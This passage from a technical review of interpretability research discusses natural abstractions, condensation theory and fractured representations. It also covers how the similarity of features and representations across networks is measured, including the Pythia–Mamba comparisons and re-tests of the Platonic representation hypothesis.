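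Wentworth has also warned against applying these results directly to language models. He thinks anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, and about language and agency in general. He would rather finish the core theory first. The warning fits his preference for images over text. It also means that most current interpretability work, which is on language models, does not test the theory in the way he intends.

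### Two results that do suggest a format

An older part of Wentworth's programme came closer to the question of format. It builds on the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which concerns data that a short summary can replace. Coin flips are the simplest case. If a coin lands heads with probability *p*, then the probability of a particular sequence of *n* flips with *k* heads is

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1 − p)ⁿ · exp(k · log(p / (1 − p)))

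The number of heads, *k*, is all that anyone needs from the data to estimate *p*. It is also a plain sum in which each flip contributes 0 or 1. The theorem is roughly that this is no accident. If the size of the summary stays fixed as independent observations accumulate, the distribution must belong to the exponential family, whose general form is

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · h(X) · exp(u(Θ) · Σᵢ gᵢ(Xᵢ))

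Here Θ stands for the unknown parameters, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the sum over the gᵢ is the summary. These distributions also have maximum entropy, so using one adds no assumptions beyond the averages of the gᵢ.

Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that interact, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. Each term in the sum may then depend on a variable and its neighbours, and a few variables may be exceptions. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote a formal proof that leaves only some technical conditions to clarify.

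If natural abstractions had this form, tool builders would have a much clearer idea of what to look for, because they could search for sums of local contributions, which a network layer can easily compute. To show that natural abstractions do have this form, Wentworth needed to prove that the interactions stay sparse after conditioning on the natural abstraction, but his proof was wrong. *Natural Abstractions* reports that by 2023 he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the whole claim was false. The generalised theorem still holds, but its link to natural abstractions is unproven. Even with that link, the theorem would describe only probability distributions in the world, and showing that networks copy their form would require a further argument.

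*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a conclusion about format by starting from the network instead. It assumes that a set of hidden concepts generates both a passage of text, *x*, and the next word, and that a language model has learned to predict that word. The model turns the passage into a vector f(x) with *m* entries. The theorem has two conditions. One is that the possible next words are diverse enough to give *m* independent comparisons between their output vectors. The other is that the passage almost completely determines the concepts. Then, approximately,

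f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of each concept's values, given x) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector. Each value of each concept therefore has its own direction, and the model adds the directions up, weighted by the log-probabilities.

The natural latent theorems don't provide this kind of statement, but it depends on assumptions about the learner that Wentworth and Lorell deliberately avoid, namely that it predicts the next word and computes its output as a language model does. It also takes the concepts as given, whereas the natural latent theorems characterise which variables would qualify. The second condition fails for ambiguous passages. Since A is unknown, a tool still has to separate the mixture, and a fixed linear read-out cannot do this in general if A has more columns than rows, as it does in superposition.

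### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that holds everything two parts of the world have in common. This definition does not explain how the shared information divides into separate concepts, a gap Chan, Lang and Jenner had noted in the earlier mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell can recover some divisions, such as a circuit's separate wires and transistors, by looking for components that are natural over different chunks of the system. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is mainly about how this division works.

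Demski's (2025) review, *Condensation*, explains the idea using an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that several answers need should therefore go in a shared notebook, because otherwise the clerk has to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks two of those questions. Ordinary data compression gives no reason to do this, since it only minimises the total length and may scramble everything together.

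*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates the scoring with a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. There are four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The scope of a piece of information is the set of words it is filed under. The table shows how many bits one has to fetch for different questions, depending on the scope of the topic bit.

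| Where the topic is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Once, for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Once, for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A system reaches the minimum for every question only if it files information at the correct scope, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. He proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree in the sense that, for each scope, what either system files there and at the larger scopes containing it determines what the other files there. A version of this result also covers imperfect scores, where some information may be filed at neighbouring scopes instead.

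*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows how this relates to natural latents. Filing a natural latent under all the observations, and each raw observation under itself, produces a condensation. The agreement between two natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. The reverse construction works when a group of variables has no further shared structure inside it. The two theories also share a demanding requirement. In a perfect condensation, every variable must by itself reveal all the shared information filed under it, as a single word reveals the topic here.

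So condensation extends natural latents more than it refutes them, although Eisenstat's aim is different. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to describe what agents have in common, without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. The mathematics doesn't yet reflect that difference, because condensation also picks out a correct set of variables under certain conditions.

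Condensation addresses the format of stored information a little more than the natural latent theorems do. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes the benefit as local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information answers a typical question. But condensation doesn't count the computation needed to read that information. A notebook in a code that takes a century to decipher scores as well as one in plain English, so the one-way permutation is as much of a problem here as before.

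Perfect condensation may also be impossible, even approximately. If a third bit records whether two independent bits match, any two of the three are independent, so there is nothing to store in a shared latent variable, yet the three together hold only two bits of information. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) proposes looking for conditions loose enough for interesting data to meet and strict enough to make the concepts nearly unique. In its clearest example, which the paper describes as rather artificial, each observation is the sum of a few dice rolls. A picture of a tree is harder because the theory needs a clear gap in scale between the shape of the tree and the shape of a branch. For a random walk, two reasonable ways of summarising the path at several scales need not match one to one, but a few variables in one summary determine each variable in the other. A tool could still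 translate between such summaries, but it would not find the same list of concepts in both.

Demski suggests two ways to use condensation in interpretability. Researchers could try to condense the activations of an existing network, or build new networks whose structure resembles a condensation. Kirchner made a start on the first. The theory includes no method for finding a good condensation, so he took features from sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, turned each into a yes-or-no concept, and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with. He then scored the results and compared them with random directions.

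On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best score. On the openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, which beat the random directions. But principal component analysis scored much better than the sparse autoencoder when GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to recognise which of 50 possible words was being repeated. The sparse autoencoder produced features for single words, each active on about 2 percent of inputs, while principal component analysis produced coarser groupings that covered more of the 50 words with the same small number of features. The score therefore depends on whether a tool's assumptions suit the structure of the concept.

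On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to his choice of word positions as the variables. The fifth word of one passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, so the assumption of an agreed division into parts already caused problems in a small experiment. He also did not test the agreement theorem itself, which would require training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same concepts to the same scopes.

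## The case that networks must be changed first

The natural latent theorems concern what information two learners must share and don't specify how either learner stores it. A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* had already objected to the instrument because of this gap.

The commenter accepts that networks trained on the same data should learn the same redundant patterns, often along with plenty of detail that isn't redundant.

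The difficulty is extracting the patterns a network has learned. The only method certain to work is to run the network. A classifier will sort the original images by the patterns it has learned, and a generator will produce a new dataset that resembles the original. Either way, all the information comes out, but only as labels or more images. The hypothesis does not guarantee a better way to extract it. The commenter concludes that researchers need to structure models so that the information ends up in a more convenient format.

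Wentworth called this basically correct, except for the claim that nothing guarantees a convenient format. His maximum-entropy results, which describe a summary as a sum of local terms, suggest a fairly convenient one. But he said it was not yet clear how to match the variables in those results to anything in a network, and he expected the data structures in real networks to have more structure than the results describe. This is a large concession, because a tool needs that match to know where to look. His reply is also weaker now, because his proof linking the maximum-entropy form to natural abstractions turned out to be wrong.

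Later in the thread, a commenter still doubted that the theory would yield much in practice "without adding further structures", and suggested that human knowledge of geometry might be one. Wentworth hoped to find the missing structures in the networks themselves.

Most interpretability researchers work with the guess behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions in a network's activations and that these directions add together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states this formally as the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis held for every concept in every network, the case for changing networks first would be much weaker.

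### One bit stored in two ways

The guess can fail badly, as a small example shows. Let *s* be 1 if a photograph shows an animal and 0 otherwise, and suppose that half of all photographs show one. Network A has a neuron that equals *s*. Network B has two neurons. Neuron 1 copies a detail *r* that is unrelated to *s*, such as whether the number of bright pixels is odd. Neuron 2 is 1 if exactly one of *r* and *s* is 1. *s* is then the parity of these two neurons, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

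| Animal (*s*) | Detail (*r*) | Network A | Network B, neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

The activations of both networks determine *s* completely, so the conditional entropy of *s* given the activations is zero, and the natural latent theorems apply to both in the same way. But in network B, neurons 1 and 2 are each on in half of the photographs with animals and half of those without, so each has zero correlation with *s*. The average state of the pair is (0.5, 0.5) whether or not there is an animal, so no direction can represent the concept.

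A linear classifier can get only three of the four rows right, as in the earlier example of the hot and cold gas. It computes w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + b from the two neurons and answers "animal" if the result is positive. To get all four rows right, it would have to satisfy

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (no animal)

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 (animal)

Adding the two conditions in the upper line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the two in the lower line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions.

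A sparse autoencoder would also miss the concept. If it has four dictionary entries, the sparsest way to reconstruct the activations exactly is to use one entry for each row of the table. "Animal" would then be split across two entries, and nothing in the dictionary would show that they belong together.

Yet one more step would make the bit readable, since ReLU(n₁ − n₂) + ReLU(n₂ − n₁) equals *s* in every row. The hard part is knowing which neurons to combine. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, which a computer could test one at a time against labelled photographs. If *s* were the parity of ten neurons, any nine of them would reveal nothing about it, and there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten to test. However, someone who knew that the format was a parity could find the ten neurons quickly by solving a set of simple equations. This partly supports Wentworth's view, since a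 correct theory of formats could make even an awkward one readable, but nobody has such a theory.

### What training leaves behind

Whether real networks do anything like this depends on how they learn. Under superposition, the best arrangement of feature directions already depends on the layer's width and how rare the features are, so two networks could store the same features but arrange them differently.

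Training changes a network's weights a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error at that moment. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that networks favour solutions they can learn in small pieces, and gave the example of a solution with an effective size of 120 parameters. A network might first learn two independent parts of size 50, then a part of size 30 that connects them. If the number of steps is proportional to e^(0.1 × size), a rate chosen here for illustration, learning the whole solution at once takes about 163,000 steps and learning it in stages takes about 320. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics properly or tested the argument.

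If the argument is right, the ten-neuron parity is unlikely, because later layers would have to learn to decode it all at once. But a network that learned its solution in parts may keep those parts. If two independent parts both had to count things, each may contain its own counter, and training puts little pressure on the network to merge the counters once both work. A tool that looked for the network's concept of number would then find two mechanisms, or perhaps only one of them.

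In a mathematical analysis, Braun (2025) finds that neither similar behavior nor similar representations in two networks guarantees the other. Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network's representations to fit the task, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. To see why weight noise might matter, consider a network that computes u · v · x. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 100, v = 0.01 give identical outputs. Adding 0.01 to both weights raises the multiplier from 1 to about 1.02 in the first case but about doubles it in the second. Requiring robustness to such noise would therefore exclude the second solution.

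### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most vivid evidence that networks can organise concepts poorly comes from image-generating networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if changing one feature also changes others that should be independent, such as when adjusting the hair colour in a generated image alters the foliage behind it. The ideal alternative is a "unified factored representation", in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

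The comparison uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Each picture came from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks and occasionally added neurons. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for all possible inputs. Each internal neuron's output can be drawn the same way, so an observer can see what every part of the network does.

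Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce each picture, using every pixel of a 256 × 256 image for 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The trained networks drew practically the same pictures as the evolved ones. Since the architecture was the same, the evolved weights were among the solutions that training could have reached.

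The networks looked very different inside. In the evolved skull, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD skull, the two sides don't become symmetric until the output, after twelve layers of irregular patchwork. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. Changing some weights of the evolved skull opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and changing one weight of the evolved apple swings the stem. Changing the weights of the SGD skull only distorts it. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but the complete set is public.

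A simple change of axes is unlikely to explain why the trained network looks less orderly than the evolved one, although an invertible linear transformation of a layer can hide its structure. Kumar and colleagues tried principal component analysis, which made the SGD skull look slightly more organised but still nothing like the evolved one. They also changed the weights along random directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes, and again got meaningful variations from the evolved network and distortions from the trained one. Networks that used only ReLU gave similar results. These checks do not cover nonlinear formats like the parity code, so Wentworth could still say that the researchers were looking at the wrong units.

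If the finding is right, it goes further than the commenter's objection. As far as anyone can see, no internal variable in the SGD skull represents the symmetry, even in an inconvenient format, and the two halves simply happen to match. This would be a failure of convergence. It also differs from superposition, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured and entangled circuitry causes superposition. In the triangle of three features in two neurons, the features are entangled, but each still has a single direction that a better choice of units can recover, while a concept split into several unconnected pieces has no single unit to recover.

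The evidence is narrow, however. Each network learned only one picture, so representing what skulls have in common would not have helped it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners that meet the same patterns repeatedly. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, eight, or trillions, but leave the experiment to others. The evolved networks are also a special sample, because people picked them out of a vast space of shapeless blobs and probably favoured pictures that could change in appealing ways.

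The skull networks may differ internally because they were reached by different routes. Among the ancestors of the evolved skull, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face-like pattern came before anything that looked like a skull. Later changes built on both. SGD instead optimized directly for the finished picture. The evolutionary algorithm is probably not the whole explanation, because in an older experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of algorithm produced more bloated networks when its target was a fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem, since they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before they develop general arithmetic.

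### Signs of order and disorder in other networks

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behavioural evidence. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake. Either it now uses a unified procedure for addition, or more training has covered the gaps between separate ones, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

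Researchers have examined the internals of a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. The network encodes the state of the board, but computes it using many local rules. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. So a network can encode a recognisable concept but compute it in a fractured way. A pragmascope might read the board correctly from such a network without identifying the positions where the rules will fail.

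Other experiments have found more orderly representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), researchers trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on sequences with known hidden factors. They could predict how many dimensions the networks would use and how the networks would divide them among the factors. The networks tended to separate the factors early in training, even when this made their predictions less accurate. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, did the same. This happened without any change to the training, which is evidence against the view that ordinary training always produces tangled representations. But the researchers knew the factors in advance, and they say that finding the dimensions used for each factor without that knowledge will require new tools.

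*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests the linear format on real language models. About 70 percent of the features in a sparse autoencoder dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries have matches in all five larger dictionaries, which have up to about 131,000 entries. Much of the structure therefore persists when the dictionary size changes, though the remaining 30 percent is compatible with either side's position.

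### What a change in training can do

If format depends on training, changing the training should change the format. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Are UFOs Real?* by adding a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They trained the main network to do its task while keeping its activations easy for the second network to reconstruct. Regular patterns compress well, so this encourages regularity without specifying its form. On the butterfly, the main network produced nearly the same picture as before, but its internal patterns followed the butterfly's structure more closely.

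Sheppard and colleagues also trained transformers on division modulo 97. A standard network fits its training examples in under 1,000 steps but solves new ones only after tens of thousands more, a delay known as grokking. With the added objective, the median network learned to generalise in about a twelfth of the steps. Both networks also used weight decay, which penalises large weights. The added objective therefore affected learning as well as making the pictures tidier. But the case for structural change needs evidence that an interpretability tool can extract more concepts from the altered networks, and nobody tested this.

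Architecture may matter as well. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) compares dense, pruned and differently layered networks with the Picbreeder networks, and finds the reusable structure only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Kumar and colleagues are cautious about architectural fixes. A mixture of experts, for example, sends different inputs to different subnetworks, which may keep unrelated functions apart but may also make each expert learn the same principle separately.

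Even clean networks need not agree with each other. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x| as an example. A network can compute it as

k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides. A network that computes p · ReLU(x) + q · ReLU(−x), with p = q = 1, has the same outputs but stores the slope twice. In experiments on this function and on Picbreeder images, Lehman and Stanley retrained networks repeatedly on only part of their input range. The unified networks forgot much less about the rest, provided that the new examples were compatible with how they represented the pattern. But between −1 and 1, |x| is also one section of a repeating triangle wave. A network that had learned the wave would be just as tidy, with a frequency where the other has a slope. Training for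 tidiness does not settle which of the two a network learns, and more varied data might.

Changing how a network is trained can also make it perform worse. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to get a network to report what it knows, considered training its predictor, the network that holds the knowledge, to be easier to interpret. Someone had suggested that two common training techniques push a network to spread each concept over many neurons: dropout, which switches off random neurons, and a penalty on large weights. The Center's researchers were open to changing the training but very wary of changes such as removing these techniques, because in the worst case they could greatly reduce performance. Polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several concepts, may simply work better, and a method designed for the worst case would then have to handle them anyway.

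The Center's researchers also saw a danger in leaving the network unchanged. If reading it requires a very complex interpretation, it is hard to tell whether researchers have found structure in the network or imposed the structure they were looking for.

### Where the positions conflict

The two positions are compatible if networks learn the same concepts and differ only in how they encode them. A theory of natural abstractions would predict which concepts to look for, and a change in architecture or training would encode them in a form that a simple tool can read.

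Wentworth's pragmascope is supposed to work on any architecture, which conflicts with the view that networks must be changed first. A tool that needs specially built networks could still help the people who build them, but it could not inspect a network that someone else had trained in the ordinary way. It would also be a poor test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because if researchers train every network to store its concepts in the same form, finding the same concepts in all of them may only reflect the training.

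A developer could train a specially built, readable network to imitate an ordinary one on every input and then inspect the copy. But the two networks could have practically the same outputs and still work differently inside, in which case anyone who studied the copy would be badly misled about the original. It would be better to translate each network's own format into a common one, as long as the translation is simple and researchers can find it without already knowing the concepts they are looking for.

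Which side is right depends mainly on five questions that experiments can address:

- Do separately trained networks hold the same concepts at all?
- Are their formats similar enough that a tool built on one network works on another, perhaps after a simple translation?
- How much of an ordinary network do the extracted concepts explain, and does the same tool return the same concepts when researchers run it again?
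- Can a theory predict the format in advance, or must researchers discover it in each kind of network?
- How much performance does a network lose when its builders make it readable, for instance by setting most of its weights to zero, and does it still use the concepts that ordinary networks use?

If ordinary networks share both concepts and formats, there is no need to change the networks. If they share only the concepts, the case for changing them depends on the drawbacks of doing so and on whether anyone can find a way to translate between their formats first.

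## Whether different networks learn the same abstractions

Both positions assume that networks converge to some degree. If every network learned different abstractions, a pragmascope would have no stable abstractions to detect, and a readable architecture would show only the concepts of one network. To test for convergence, researchers need to measure how similar two networks' internal representations are, and the result depends heavily on the measure they choose.

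### Ways to measure similarity

The most direct method matches individual features. Researchers run the same text through both networks and record how strongly each feature fires on each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They then look for the closest counterpart of each feature *i*:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, wⱼ)

Here vᵢ lists the strengths of feature *i* in the first network, and wⱼ lists those of feature *j* in the second. This test is relevant because a pragmascope would also have to match individual concepts. But it requires first dividing each network into features, and two features for the same theme get a low score if they respond most strongly to different examples of it.

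Other measures ignore features and compare how the two networks arrange a set of inputs. The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes the *k* closest neighbours of each input in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages the share they have in common over all *n* inputs:

(1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by computing the distance between each network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a related comparison using similarities instead of distances, and gives most weight to the few directions in which the activations vary most.

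These measures can disagree completely. Suppose that two networks each place six pictures along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, every picture's nearest neighbour is the other member of its pair, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. Yet the fifteen distances between pictures in A correlate with those in B at only about 0.04, because A puts the vehicles next to the animals, while B puts the trees next to them.

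High scores on all these measures would not show that two networks share a concept, since the networks can treat the same pictures as alike for different reasons. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that such scores may reflect spurious correlation and argues for studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

### A transformer and a Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) matched features between Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Transformers have attention heads, which copy information directly from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries forward an internal state that it updates at every token. The two models have equally wide layers, divide text into the same tokens and were trained on the same text, so architecture is the main difference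 between them.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They then ran a million tokens through the models and searched all of Mamba's roughly 590,000 features for the best match to each Pythia feature. The best of so many candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they repeated the search with random features that were active just as rarely. For comparison, they matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

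| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' random seed | 0.806 |
| The language model's random seed | 0.725 |
| The architecture | 0.681 |
| Random features instead of Mamba's | Almost always below 0.2 |

More than 55 percent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. The average was only 0.044 lower for Mamba than for the second Pythia. Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the average by 0.194, so the tool introduces more disagreement than the architecture does. Individual neurons matched far worse, averaging 0.291, which fits Wentworth's complaint that neurons are the wrong unit. Matching features also tend to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 most often has its match near Mamba's layer 8.

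Most of the best matches are simple features that respond to a single token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. Two features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.830, but two that both responded to books and similar works had a correlation of only 0.355. A low score may therefore mean that Mamba lacks the concept, or only that its version of the feature fires more strongly on other examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture.

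The study is good evidence for the convergence claim across two architectures, but weaker evidence about abstractions of the world, because a feature for a comma reflects the text format that both models share. It also mildly supports human-compatibility, since most of the features with the poorest matches made no sense to people either.

The researchers also compared an algorithm. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", a language model tends to predict "Curie" next. Transformers do this with an induction circuit of two attention heads. The first copies information about "Marie" into the position of "Curie". When "Marie" appears again, the second head finds the position after the earlier "Marie" and copies the word there.

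To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers ran the model on a second text with a different word in place of "Curie". They transplanted activations from this run into the original one, one path at a time, and measured how far the correct answer's score fell. The internal state in layer 17 mattered most, layer 20 mattered less, and the other layers hardly mattered.

Mamba uses the same two steps, storing the pair and looking it up later, but it stores the pair one token late. One of its components blends each token with the few before it. This component combines "Marie" and "Curie" at the token after "Curie", and the model writes the pair into its state only then. Wang and colleagues do not know why the delay occurs. It is a small example of the difference between information and format, since a tool that searched for the pair where a transformer stores it would look one position too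 early. The researchers judged the circuits similar by inspection, not with a numerical score.

### How language models arrange their features

Two networks could have the same features but arrange them differently. For example, the direction for "angry" might lie near "furious" and far from "Tuesday" in one network but not in the other. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks share the same arrangement. They paired autoencoder features by correlation, much as Wang and colleagues did, and then compared the dictionary directions of the paired features.

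They used RSA and a less strict measure, SVCCA, which keeps the main dimensions of each set of directions and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between the two sets. SVCCA is therefore unaffected by stretching as well as rotation. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. Random pairings of the features scored 0.009 and 0.0004, respectively. The two arrangements clearly share some structure, but they match much less closely when compared by their actual distances than when stretching is allowed.

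Some groups of related concepts scored higher. Between two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83 and 126 calendar features had 0.65, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for shuffled pairs. But between an older and a newer Gemma, the 21 country features scored 0.39, which was not statistically significantly higher than the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

Lan and colleagues filtered the features heavily before computing these scores. They dropped features for punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. In most comparisons about a fifth of the pairs remained. Testing the directions of pairs chosen for firing together is not circular, because features can fire together without having matching directions. In some cases the paired features fired together fairly reliably, with an average correlation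 of 0.6, but the SVCCA score was only 0.03. The high scores cannot be assumed to hold for the four fifths of pairs that were dropped. The study supports convergence on part of what language models represent, and only for models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its re-tests

Language models might learn similar abstractions only because they were trained on the same text, so comparing networks that receive different kinds of input is a harder test. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. This is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, but it also predicts that agreement will increase with capability.

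Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the models' representations. The better a language model was at language, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

The overlap was small, however, and the case for convergence rested mainly on the upward trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models. This means that an image and its caption shared 1.35 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

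**Larger networks get higher scores by chance.** Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons for this. One is width. If two networks with layers of width d₁ and d₂ process *n* inputs and have nothing in common, the expected squared size of the table of covariances between their activations is still

d₁ · d₂ / (n − 1)

when the activations have unit variance and are uncorrelated within each network. Measures such as CKA build on this table, so wider networks look more alike. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

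The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. If each comparison had an independent 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck, the best of 20 would look impressive 64 percent of the time. Layers of one network are not independent, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and repeated the whole search over layers each time. They took the score *c* that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

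calibrated score = max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

A raw score *s* of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if *c* is 0.4. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on distances or on the overall geometry.

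*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. In the example of six pictures, the trees share three of their five links. On the original 1,024 image-caption pairs, this measure also rose with model size after calibration, and across the 204 model pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

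Much of the tree is local, though. If no two distances are equal, it contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up more than half of its links. Some of the agreement between the two measures is therefore automatic. In the six-picture example, the two trees share the three links within pairs but none of the links between pairs.

You and colleagues then asked whether the networks also agree on the length of the links they share. They gave each shared link a weight of

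exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, the local measure kept 39 percent of its value and the global one 35 percent. At τ = 0.01 both kept about 6 percent. Some fall was certain, because at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of just 5 percent reduces a link's weight to less than a hundredth. It is more telling that the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter.

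Comparing ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 items is a coarse test of whether two models agree. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles to match with, so two models can pick the same ones because neither has a better option. With millions of images, a vision model can pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make, so the two models can disagree even though both choices are sensible.

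Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models that work with the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as their collections grew in the same way. The agreement between image and text models was stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent. The trend with language ability also held at that coarse level, but it disappeared for ten neighbours in a collection of a million.

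Newer language models also did not continue the trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used two older language benchmarks.

Short captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which might explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with labelled photographs and captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with longer captions but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Measured by RSA, agreement between image and text models was then 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. The figure rose to 77 to 85 percent for the ordering of pictures within a single category, so the models differ more in how they lay out the whole collection than in how they order pictures within a category. The score was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three main dimensions of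 each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

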